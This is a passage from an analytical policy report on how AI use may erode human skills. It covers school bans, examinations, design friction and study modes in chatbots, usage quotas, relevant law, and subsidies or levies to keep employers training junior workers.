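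For pupils with disabilities, the argument sometimes fails completely. A blind pupil who listens to a history text is still learning history, and it would be absurd to tell them to learn to read print first. Software that reads text aloud could greatly help a pupil with dyslexia in history but hinder them in a lesson on decoding words. New York leaves such decisions to the team that writes the pupil's individual plan, which seems better than any general rule.

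Translation software raises the same issue for children who have just arrived in the country. A twelve-year-old who reads only Spanish can use it to understand a mathematics problem and then solve it unaided. If the software also translates every English assignment, the child may finish the year knowing little English. In all these cases, it matters most whether the tool does the part of the work that the lesson is meant to teach. Exempting a whole group of pupils can't account for that, but it does prevent the worse mistake of shutting them out of lessons.

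### Objections to the bans

The most obvious weakness of limits at school is that they don't reach pupils at home. A district can block a chatbot on its own laptops, but most teenagers can reach one on a phone. If a pupil does three quarters of their writing at home, a rule that works perfectly at school covers only a quarter of it. For a sixteen-year-old, blocking chatbots on school laptops therefore achieves little unless the school also changes the work it sets, for example by moving important practice into the classroom. New York does this in a small way by keeping Edia out of homework. The problem is smaller for young children, because they get less homework and their parents have more control over their devices.

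Teachers can't reliably enforce limits on AI by spotting AI text. Blume notes that some software adds a few errors or current slang to make an essay look like a student's own. A school that accuses pupils based on a guess will also accuse some who wrote every word themselves. Teachers can avoid relying on detection by watching pupils write.

It is also hard to say what a ban covers. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, quotes the Stanford education professor Victor Lee, who thinks it may be impossible to turn generative AI off for whole schools. Google puts AI summaries above its search results, and some translation, slide design and predictive text tools now use the same technology. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with the search summaries, but they can hardly avoid seeing them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, calls it "a lazy argument"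 to conclude that schools shouldn't try, and she has a point. Lee suspects that districts mainly mean to block tools that write students' essays or solve their mathematics problems. Those are the uses that matter for the argument from sequence, since a machine-made slide layout does little harm to someone learning history.

Another worry is that pupils will fall behind in using AI. This is a weak objection to Norway's limits, because pupils there can start under supervision at 14 and have several years to learn. AI tools also change so fast that much of what a seven-year-old learned about them would be out of date by graduation. The objection is stronger in New York, where most high school students will get two 45-minute lessons on AI a year, and stronger still in Los Angeles, where seventeen-year-olds close to starting work lose access at school. Nobody can yet say how much an early start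 helps, because a child who first used ChatGPT at six, when it came out in late 2022, is only about ten now.

Bans could also widen the gap between rich and poor. Wealthier parents can pay a human tutor, or sit with their child and make sure a chatbot gives hints instead of answers. Other children may lose the only supervised AI tutoring they would have had. How much they lose depends on the quality of the AI tutor. In the Turkish experiment, students with the specially designed tutor did no better on the final test than students without AI, though other studies have found gains. Poorer children could also end up worse off if they use an ordinary chatbot at home unsupervised. Staffed homework sessions after school would help with both problems. New York plans to issue guidance to its after-school programmes, but providing adults to help children with their homework would be more useful.

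### No results yet

The three policies are only about three months old, and no evaluation of them has appeared. New York has asked a coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts to assess the moratorium and make recommendations in April 2027. It is also developing what it calls a limited evaluation plan for the pilots. Los Angeles expects its committee to report by the end of the school year, and Norway intends to update its recommendations as research develops.

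New York will find it difficult to learn much from its moratorium. The rule began in every elementary and middle school at once, so the city has no similar schools to compare them with. High schools apply to join the pilots, so those taking part may have more enthusiastic teachers or stronger students. If more classes apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and give all the applicants the same test without AI in June. That would be inexpensive and fairly convincing, but it wouldn't show whether children who had no AI at eleven write better at sixteen, which is closer to the policy's promised benefit.

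### Examinations

Schools can also leave AI available and change what counts towards the grade. If most of the grade depends on supervised work, a student who lets a chatbot do the homework gains little and may do badly later. Schools then don't have to monitor students at home or guess who wrote an essay. Stortinget (2026) has considered proposals to give every Norwegian school a secure browser, which schools could use for written tests throughout the year, and to hold more examinations with limited aids, including oral examinations. Another proposal asked the government to consider having pupils do more of the mathematics examination without aids.

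Frequent tests would probably work better than a single final one. Students who use AI often misjudge how much they have learned, and a final examination may reveal the problem too late to fix it. A short piece of supervised writing every few weeks would reveal it earlier and also give students practice.

Oral examinations are harder to fake and let a teacher follow up a vague answer, but they take a lot of time. At fifteen minutes per student, a class of thirty takes seven and a half hours, and five such classes would take most of a working week. Shy students and those still learning the language may also know more than they manage to say. Supervised writing takes less of the teacher's time, but students can't do a month's research in two hours. For longer projects, a teacher could combine the two by having students write the plan in class, finish the project at home with whatever tools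 they like, and then answer a few questions about it.

These reforms suit teenagers better than small children, because a seven-year-old won't resist using a chatbot for the sake of an examination nine years away. This is a good reason to keep AI out of the early grades, where children have to practise under adult supervision anyway, and to rely more on examinations as pupils get older. Los Angeles could use them to protect its older students' learning without blocking AI for everybody.

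### Unaided stages in professional training

Adults entering a profession are beginners too, and their mistakes can hurt other people. Doctors and lawyers usually have to pass supervised examinations before they can practise, so licensing bodies could use these examinations to make candidates show that they can work without AI. Most programmers need no licence, so a university or an employer would have to set any such test for them.

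The stage should cover the skills trainees will later need to check AI's work. For programmers, debugging is a good candidate, since the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind on it. A new lawyer could research a question and write the memo alone, then compare it with an AI's version and look up every case the AI cites. A junior radiologist could begin with old scans with known diagnoses, where an error harms no patient.

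A test is a better way to end the stage than a date. The hospital could let juniors use AI once their unaided readings are about as accurate as it requires of its reserve radiologists. Fast learners would move on early, and slow learners would get more practice instead of finishing a fixed six months without the skill.

A long stage without AI will be more worthwhile for some skills than for others. In the colonoscopy studies described earlier, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, with no clear sign that it held back their training. On that evidence, keeping AI from every trainee for a year could lead to missed polyps and little gain in skill. Supervisors could instead let trainees complete part of each examination without AI and then repeat that part with it on, much as the reserve radiologists could record their own diagnosis first.

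## Rules for the design and use of AI products

A school can keep AI out of its lessons, but it has little control over the chatbot on a pupil's phone, and most adults have no teacher or licensing body to limit their use. Rules for AI products would reach both pupils and adults. A regulator could require chatbots to ask for the user's own attempt before answering, to give hints by default, or to stop after a certain amount of use. There are also far fewer AI companies to supervise than schools and employers. Deciding what to require is harder, because researchers have tested only a few such features, mostly in sessions of an hour or less.

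### Why developers are unlikely to act alone

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that AI companies have no clear economic reason to prevent deskilling. An assistant that makes its users think can look like a worse product, and one that tells them to take a break loses traffic. Skill loss is also harder to spot than a hateful reply, because it can happen over hundreds of conversations in which every answer was correct and polite. The paper adds that companies prioritize harms the law already covers, and that academic researchers tend to follow the industry's lead and pick problems where they can make quick progress.

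Users seem unlikely to put the missing pressure on AI companies. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Participants most often reported feeling more capable, though many also worried about losing abilities. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot for a simple sum because he feared he was "getting dumb". But on the whole, participants did not plan to change how they used AI. Beacock and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, had recruited people who already used AI heavily, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped because of such worries. Even so, heavy users like these seem unlikely to demand a product that does less for them.

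Chalkidis and Søgaard also tried to measure the neglect. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on cognitive or mental-health harms, none of them about deskilling. Their search terms included "deskill" and "offload", so they could have missed papers that describe the problem in other words. They also left out the main conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers who study how people use software often publish. They then examined companies' technical reports and similar material from 2022 to 2025 on seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. They describe concerns about over-reliance as "distinctly underplayed" in these documents, but give no count. These findings are good evidence that technical AI research has given deskilling little attention, though other fields have given it more.

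### Making people think before they see the answer

Design friction makes the user think or act before receiving AI output. Much of the research on it builds on cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

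Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds. These three kinds of friction worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | AI immediately | AI with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
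| Repeated the AI's mistake | | 64% | 48% |

Friction reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people who faced friction still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all questions, friction barely changed accuracy, presumably because people also missed or rejected some good suggestions.

Users may dislike friction less than is often assumed. Buçinca and colleagues found that, on average, people rated the designs with friction as more complex but did not like or trust them significantly less. People who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong, but this is only a correlation. More worryingly, friction worked best for people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, their rate of getting the whole replacement right rose from 2 to 11 percent, while everybody else's rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant.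 The people most tempted to delegate may therefore benefit least.

Some kinds of friction may not help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to answer what-if questions about how changing a step would affect the result, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that either exercise was better than none. Users nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company guided by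 customer satisfaction would have chosen the worse design.

### Whether friction preserves skill

Both trials measured how well people catch an AI's mistakes while using it. Enfeeblement depends on what people can do once they no longer have the AI, and the results on that are weaker.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and others practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them returned to judge new claims without an AI answer. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first, and possibly a little worse. Every group had practised, so the study can't show whether anyone gained or lost skill overall. But it is evidence against the assumption that showing people the evidence first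 is enough to make them learn.

Charging for help is another kind of friction. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. For 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for the position of an object. Each request cost one group 0.1 points and the other 0.18, while a solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. People charged the higher price asked about half as often (an average of 3.3 times, compared with 6.7), although the difference was only weakly significant. After the help ended, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been charged the lower price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those charged the higher price and 92 for those who had worked without AI. The higher price may therefore have prevented a slowdown.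 But charging for every request would also discourage useful questions and burden poorer users most.

### Showing people how they use AI

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to change people's habits without making answers harder to get. In the study, 704 British adults practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only if the user asked for one. After each problem, some people received a short AI-written message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what they might watch for next time. Others were offered points with no cash value, ten for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance and one if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group got both the messages and the points.

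| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

In the two feedback groups combined, the messages raised scores by five or six points, to about the level of people who had no AI. Maier and colleagues call this improvement significant based on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the expected direction. The usual 95 percent confidence interval just includes no effect, so the result needs repeating. The feedback didn't stop people from asking for a first complete answer, but it did seem to make them less likely to keep asking. After one such request, people asked for the next answer 56 percent of the time with feedback and 70 percent without it.

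The points made people use the assistant less, but did not improve their scores. Regulators who try to reduce AI use in general may get the same result, since people can give up the helpful uses along with the harmful ones.

The assistant alone did not significantly lower scores, whereas in Liu and colleagues' similar experiments with fractions, people did worse after losing their chatbot. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer was already a form of friction. Fewer than 40 percent of the people who had only the assistant ever asked for a complete answer, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' users mainly asked for answers. The experiments also differed in other ways, and the newer result is uncertain enough that the assistant could still have lowered scores considerably. If the explanation is right, though, a regulator could do a lot of good with a mild rule requiring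 study software to give guidance first and the full answer on request, which would take users only one more message.

### Hints instead of answers

A tutor-like assistant goes further and withholds the solution. The tutor in the Turkish classroom experiment largely prevented the harm that ordinary GPT-4 caused, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that this required only adding instructions and guardrails to the same model. Any company that offers a chatbot could do something similar. The paper also describes a trial with 968 participants in which people practised empathic communication themselves while the AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.

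The large AI companies already offer modes of this kind, such as ChatGPT's study mode and Gemini's Guided Learning. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial with over 300 college students preparing for two exams. Students offered study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics than students using Google Search and YouTube. In neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems reduced some students' study time.

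These results are encouraging, but a regulator would want to know whether students do better with study mode than with the ordinary chatbot it would replace under a rule. OpenAI had no group using the ordinary chatbot, and students might have done just as well with it, or much worse. The study sessions also lasted only about 40 minutes, and OpenAI accepts that what matters is whether the gains last.

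Some AI tutors may work partly because humans supervise them. In the British classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), students tutored by Google's LearnLM model did better on new problems than students who got prewritten hints. But a human tutor supervised the AI's sessions, and a company could not provide that for everyone who uses a chatbot.

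Withholding answers can also backfire. Maier and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that users may switch to an unrestricted assistant if one is available. This is another reason to prefer a default that gives hints first over one that never gives the answer.

### How many people choose the harder option

Users have to turn on study mode themselves, according to Linewize's *ChatGPT Launches Study Mode*. OpenAI reports the results of its trial but not how many users ever turn the mode on. The nearest evidence comes from AI tutors that universities have built into courses. In a chemistry course described in *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026), 93 percent of 660 students tried the tutor at least once, but those who used it sent an average of 4.6 prompts. Students in a small business course averaged 184.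 The weaker chemistry students tended to ask the tutor for help before trying a problem themselves.

In the survey of 330 students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 66 percent chose hints as the help they wanted from a tutor, and only 3 percent chose being given the answer. These preferences contrast with what Liu and colleagues' users did, though the two groups were doing different tasks. If many people want to think for themselves but ask for the answer when it is one click away, giving hints by default would help them do what they say they prefer.

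Leaving the choice to users could also widen existing gaps. In *Learners and educators are AI's new "super users"*, Google acknowledges a "5% problem", the risk that only the most privileged or motivated learners benefit. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing study mode* describes a plan to train the behaviour directly into the company's main models. That would reach people who never open the settings, but also people who don't want a lesson, such as an accountant who urgently needs a spreadsheet formula. A rule would therefore have to identify learners, most simply by covering school accounts and users under eighteen.

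Chalkidis and Søgaard want assistants to ask users more questions, even outside education. When they added such an instruction to the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and requested a recipe, it responded with questions that might prompt the user to check the fridge. They call their examples "toy" and did not test them on users. Such questions might improve the meal without helping the user learn to cook.

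### Reminders and quotas

The same paper proposes that assistants should sometimes encourage people to stop using them. As a soft measure, an assistant would suggest a break after a fixed time or when it detects signs of over-reliance. Chalkidis and Søgaard expect the people who most need the suggestion to ignore it, as many smokers and gamblers ignore warnings. They therefore think hard quotas, after which the system stops responding, will most likely be necessary. Companies already use this technology to cut off people on free plans for several hours once they have used up their allowance.

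Chalkidis and Søgaard report no trial of either measure, and their quota suits addiction better than deskilling. A time limit may help someone who talks to an AI companion for six hours a day. But one student can copy ten answers in five minutes, while another spends an hour arguing with a chatbot about a single proof. A 30-minute daily limit would stop only the second student, who is probably learning more.

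A limit on full solutions would make more sense. A pupil could have, say, three a day and as many hints as they liked. The software would then have to recognise a full solution, which is easy with fractions but difficult when a pupil asks for an essay one paragraph at a time.

Quotas are also easy to evade. A user who runs out on one chatbot can open another, so an effective limit would require companies to share records of each person's use, which would considerably weaken privacy. People can also download some capable models, including DeepSeek's, and run them without the company's limits. They are less likely to evade mild friction, because few people would install their own model to avoid sending one extra message.

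### What existing law requires

China has come closest to regulating dependence on AI. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, its 2026 Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services cover mental risk assessments, time quotas and reminders that the user is not talking to a person, though they consider the exact scope unclear. A draft from December 2025 called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, which is milder than a quota. The measures aim to prevent chatbots that behave like people from harming users' mental health. As described, they do not address what users can do unaided, although a plain homework tool could harm a pupil's algebra skills more than a human-like chatbot would.

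The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem through oversight and training. Under Article 14, as enacted in 2024, companies must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust the machine. But a recruiter could be aware of this bias and still have forgotten how to assess an application without the system.

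Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff, and others who operate AI on their behalf, enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. This knowledge is different from the skills AI may erode, since an employee can know how a language model works and still be unable to write a clear report. The duty also doesn't cover a company's customers or a teenager using a chatbot at home.

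In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, the proposal would pause many provisions, including those on high-risk systems, and ease the duty to ensure AI literacy. More importantly for enfeeblement, even the original articles set no level of unaided performance for anyone to maintain. They don't require developers to measure whether users' skills decline, and they attach no consequence to such a decline. The Act's ban on subliminal techniques is unlikely to help either, since Chalkidis and Søgaard think it would not apply to dependence that a developer did not intend.

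Some developers have written rules of their own. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them not to encourage reliance that is against the user's real interests, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the answer should be different if they have said they want to improve. This standard is sensible for a single conversation, although users often won't mention what they hope to learn. It also can't solve the commons problem that Russell described.

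### Testing whether a rule works

The easiest thing for a regulator to test is the product's replies. HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark released in 2025, grades how well chatbots' replies support human agency, for example by encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. Such a test is cheap enough to repeat for every new model. But it can show only that a chatbot gives the kind of reply the benchmark's designers think is good for people, not that the reply actually helps them. The what-if questions in the writing trial, for example, would probably also have seemed helpful before they were tested on people.

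Records of real conversations would provide better evidence, if we can tell from them who is learning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) examines this in two studies in which people solved game-like problems with an AI assistant and then similar ones alone. The researchers first screened people for their ability to write prompts, so their findings might not hold for less practised users.

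An auditor would also need to know what to measure. Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they improved, whereas the number of times they asked did not, once the researchers controlled for initial ability and independent effort. A company that reported only how often its users ask for answers would therefore omit the more useful measure. But that measure is harder to collect outside a puzzle experiment, because a chatbot company can't tell whether a pupil spent the ten minutes before asking working on paper or doing something else.

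OpenAI is developing a broader set of measures that combines automatic grading of conversations with standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking and memory. OpenAI says it is studying these measures with the University of Tartu and Stanford, among nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. When the company announced the project in March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted that nobody had yet published long-term results. The study could fill a large gap in the evidence, but a regulator would still want someone other than the product's seller to run the official test.

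That test should include a period without AI, because how well people perform with AI is a misleading guide to how they will perform without it. When Wu and colleagues used people's performance during the AI phase to predict how they would do afterwards, they overestimated those who had used the AI and underestimated those who had not. A developer could randomly assign volunteers to its ordinary product, a version with the required feature, or no AI. An independent body could then test all of them without AI at the end of the trial and again some months later.

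Such a trial needn't be very large. Maier and colleagues calculated that they needed 139 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference a third as large would take nine times as many, or about 1,250 per group, which is few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Keeping people in the trial would be harder. In the study of health claims, 14 percent had dropped out after about eight days. The independent body would also have to change the tested skills from year to year without notice, or developers could protect only the skills they knew would be tested, such as fractions.

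## Paying for training and reserving work for people

Rules that make chatbots better teachers don't give employers a reason to hire beginners. Lawyers, programmers and officials learn much of what they know on the job, from more experienced colleagues. If AI does the routine part of that work more cheaply, employers may stop hiring the people who would have learned from it. Governments can change what training costs or require that certain work be done by people rather than AI.

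### Why firms may train too few people

Suppose training a junior lawyer costs a firm 10 more than having AI do the same work. The training produces an expert worth 16, after wages, to whichever firm employs them, but half the time the expert leaves for a rival. The firm can expect to get back only 8, a loss of 2, so it chooses the AI. If it had trained the lawyer, the rival's expected gain would have been 8, and the two firms together would have expected to gain 6. The rival's gain is an externality, a benefit of the firm's choice that goes to someone else. A subsidy of more than 2 would make training worthwhile for the firm.

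An industry can run short of experts in this way even if every firm sees the shortage coming, because each would rather hire an expert than train one. Some firms don't look that far ahead. The consultancy BCG surveyed 70 senior executives, and 53 percent named slower development of junior staff as a symptom of declining skills. Only one in ten companies had a company-wide strategy or targeted measures against deskilling, and a third had never explicitly discussed the problem. The sample is small, and BCG sells advice to companies, so these figures are only a rough guide.

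Poaching is a better reason for a subsidy than neglect. A firm that neglects its own future will bear much of the loss, so a warning might be enough to change its mind. The law firm in the example has already done the calculation correctly, so a warning wouldn't change its decision.

### Whether trainees could pay for their own training

The standard reply to worries about poaching comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Investment in Human Capital* (1964) that trainees pay for general skills themselves by accepting lower wages. In a fully competitive labour market, firms bid for an expert until the wage equals the expert's full value. The expert would then receive the whole 16, and neither firm would gain anything from the training. A trainee should therefore be willing to give up 10 in wages now to earn 16 more later, for a net gain of 6, and the training would go ahead without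 a subsidy.

Becker writes the wage during training as

$$W_0 = MP_0 - k,$$

where $MP_0$ is the value of what the trainee produces and $k$ is what the firm spends on the training. If a junior's routine work is worth 50 and the training costs 20, the firm can pay a wage of 30. But if AI can do the same work for 10, the junior's work is worth only 10 to the firm, and the wage becomes −10. The junior would have to pay to work there. That might still be a good investment, but few people in their early twenties could afford it.

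Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds a model of economic growth around this limit. Novices in the model have no savings, can't accept a wage below zero and can't borrow against their future skill, because a lender can't repossess it. They can offer only their labour in exchange for training, and automation makes that labour less valuable. Automation raises output at first but can slow later growth, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because some novices learn from weaker experts. Later growth speeds up instead if AI lets the best experts supervise many more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence fits slower growth better, though there is little direct evidence on whether AI changes who learns from whom.

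Becker's reply can fail even when trainees have money. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, point out that an employer can promise training in return for low pay and then keep the trainee on ordinary work. Courts would struggle to enforce the promise, since much of the training is advice and practice. Labour markets are also less competitive than Becker assumed. Changing jobs is difficult, and outsiders can't easily judge what someone has learned, so experts often earn less than their work is worth. A later employer then gets part of the benefit of the training, as the rival does in the law firm example.

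These imperfections also give firms some reason to pay for training in general skills, which they never do in Becker's theory. Acemoglu and Pischke cite a 1991 German survey in which firms with at least 500 employees bore a net cost of about 7,500 marks a year per apprentice, even on very conservative assumptions. Firms will probably provide some general training, but less than would be best for everyone.

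### When AI makes apprenticeships unprofitable

Junior workers have traditionally covered the cost of their training by doing routine work. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of a first-year lawyer whose firm bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for the lawyer's contract review. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income and may not want to train the lawyer.

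Garicano and Luis Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI makes novices less valuable by taking over the simplest work, but it can also make experts more productive, which gives novices more to learn. They compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than $e$ (about 2.72) times as much, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, further advances in AI could make whole careers unviable.

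A stripped-down version of the bargain shows where the number comes from. Suppose the junior works for nothing but can leave at any time, so the senior passes on knowledge just fast enough to make staying worthwhile. The junior's output then grows at the interest rate $r$ until it reaches an expert's output, $X$, after $T$ years. In today's money, the senior receives

$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,Xe^{-r(T-t)}\,dt = TXe^{-rT}.$$

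This is highest when $T = 1/r$, which means the junior starts at $X/e$, or about 37 percent of an expert's output. AI that can't produce more than that doesn't reduce the senior's return. If AI reaches half of an expert's output, the junior has to start from there, and the senior's return falls by about 6 percent. If it reaches four fifths, the return falls by about half. These figures assume that AI doesn't change the expert's output, so the return would fall by less if AI also helped experts.

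Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes a private remedy in which trainees agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after training. In the law firm example, training breaks even when the expert has a 62.5 percent chance of staying, since $0.625 \times 16 = 10$. A contract that raised the chance from 50 percent to above that level would make training profitable without public money. But the trainee bears the cost of such a contract and may be stuck with a bad employer.

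### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is making it harder to enter skilled work comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$). More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

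Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Both findings are consistent with firms replacing entry-level work with AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues present them as descriptive and say they can't establish how much of the decline AI caused. Part of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks considerably when they adjust for other differences between occupations, as this comparison shows.

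| Adjustment | Employment shortfall, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| Exposure to higher interest rates | 17.8% |
| Working from home | 15.2% |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1% |
| All three | 8.0% |

The last figure is not statistically significant, but the adjustment for education is hard to interpret. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so graduates may have faced a bad market for some other reason. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found some divergence before ChatGPT existed, and a smaller gap in national surveys than in their payroll data.

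Other researchers disagree about whether junior employment or hiring has declined. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies that found falling employment or hiring among young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. It also describes a study in which job advertisements fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

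Even a proven fall in hiring wouldn't prove a loss of skill, since some of the people who weren't hired may be learning elsewhere. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another study of employment records, notes that its data cover neither training nor later careers. Skill could also decline while hiring stays stable. In testimony to the US Senate, Heck warned that AI can "hollow out" an entry-level job by removing what a worker learns from doing it. To find out whether juniors are becoming experts, a government would have to test them after a few years as well as count new hires.

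Starting pay offers a small test of Becker's theory. If junior workers were accepting lower wages in exchange for training, starting pay should have fallen in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and young workers' starting pay. This doesn't refute Becker, because their figures leave out bonuses and firms may have become more selective in hiring. But it gives no sign that lower wages are preserving entry-level jobs.

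### Subsidies for training and hiring

A government can pay employers a fixed sum for each trainee. In September 2026, Canada opened a programme that lets employers apply for 10,000 dollars to hire apprentices in the skilled trades, as Canadian HR Reporter's *$10,000* (2026) describes. It is one of five new programmes in an 8-billion-dollar effort to end a shortage of tradespeople. Canada is paying for electricians and welders, but the same method would work for the office juniors whose work AI can do.

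The main waste is paying for training that would have happened anyway. Suppose firms would train 80 juniors without help, and a subsidy of 3 per junior raises this to 100. The state pays 300 for 20 more trained juniors, so each extra one costs it 15, while the two firms in the law firm example gained only 6 from each junior. Most of the 300 is a transfer to employers rather than a loss to society, but the state still has to raise it in taxes.

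According to Workshift, a French reform that included a large subsidy more than doubled the number of apprentices, to a million, in five years. Most of the growth was in higher education. The total doesn't show how many apprentices would have received similar training without the reform. In an August 2026 paper, Rachel Lipson, a former adviser to the Biden administration, recommends more apprenticeships as one response to AI, but warns that subsidies can be wasted and job-specific skills can become obsolete.

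A government can reduce the waste by paying only for increases. *A Future That Works*, by the American employment and training non-profit JFF, supports a tax credit worth 20 percent of a firm's training spending above a three-year baseline. The training must lead to a recognised credential and go to workers who earn 82,000 dollars or less. If the law firm could count its whole extra cost of 10, the credit would be worth 2, just enough for it to break even. The baseline also excludes firms that cut training by less than they otherwise would have. A firm that would have cut its trainees from 100 to 60, but kept 80 in the hope of a credit, would get nothing.

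What counts as training matters as much as the amount. Congressman Sam Liccardo's bill of June 2026 would give companies tax credits for training and hiring workers to support the country's AI workforce (ABC7 San Francisco, *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce*, 2026). The credits may help people find jobs, but a course on operating AI agents wouldn't teach anyone to do the work when the agents fail. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that a subsidy can be a pure windfall if the government can't observe whether training took place. In Germany, apprentices take a rigorous outside examination, and local industry bodies check that firms are fit to train them. A subsidy meant to prevent enfeeblement could follow this model by withholding part of the money until trainees pass an examination without AI.

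An examination also makes a trainee's skill visible to rival firms, which may then offer more to hire them away. Acemoglu and Pischke note that certification can reduce training for this reason. The subsidy might therefore need to be larger than it would be without an examination. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore's SkillsFuture programme refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs for firms that provide certified training, much more than a 20 percent credit would.

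Kinder (2026), in *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*, proposes residency as another precedent. New American doctors spend several years treating patients under supervision, and the federal government pays teaching hospitals part of the cost. The model suits efforts to prevent enfeeblement because it pays for supervised practice. It would be harder to copy in consulting or software, which have no agreed stages of training and no licence at the end.

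### Levies and taxes

A training levy makes firms that benefit from other firms' trainees share the cost of training. Each firm pays into a fund, and those that train draw money out. Suppose two law firms each pay 3 and can reclaim it by training one junior, which costs 10. Each can expect to gain 8 from its own trainee and 8 from its rival's. Both have a reason to train, because otherwise they lose the 3 they paid in. If both do, each gets its 3 back and ends up 6 ahead.

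Under Britain's apprenticeship levy, which dates from 2017, large employers pay roughly 0.5 percent of their wage bill and can use the money for apprenticeship training. But because the levy is based on wages, a firm that replaces half its staff with AI pays about half as much, even though it may now be doing much less to train anyone.

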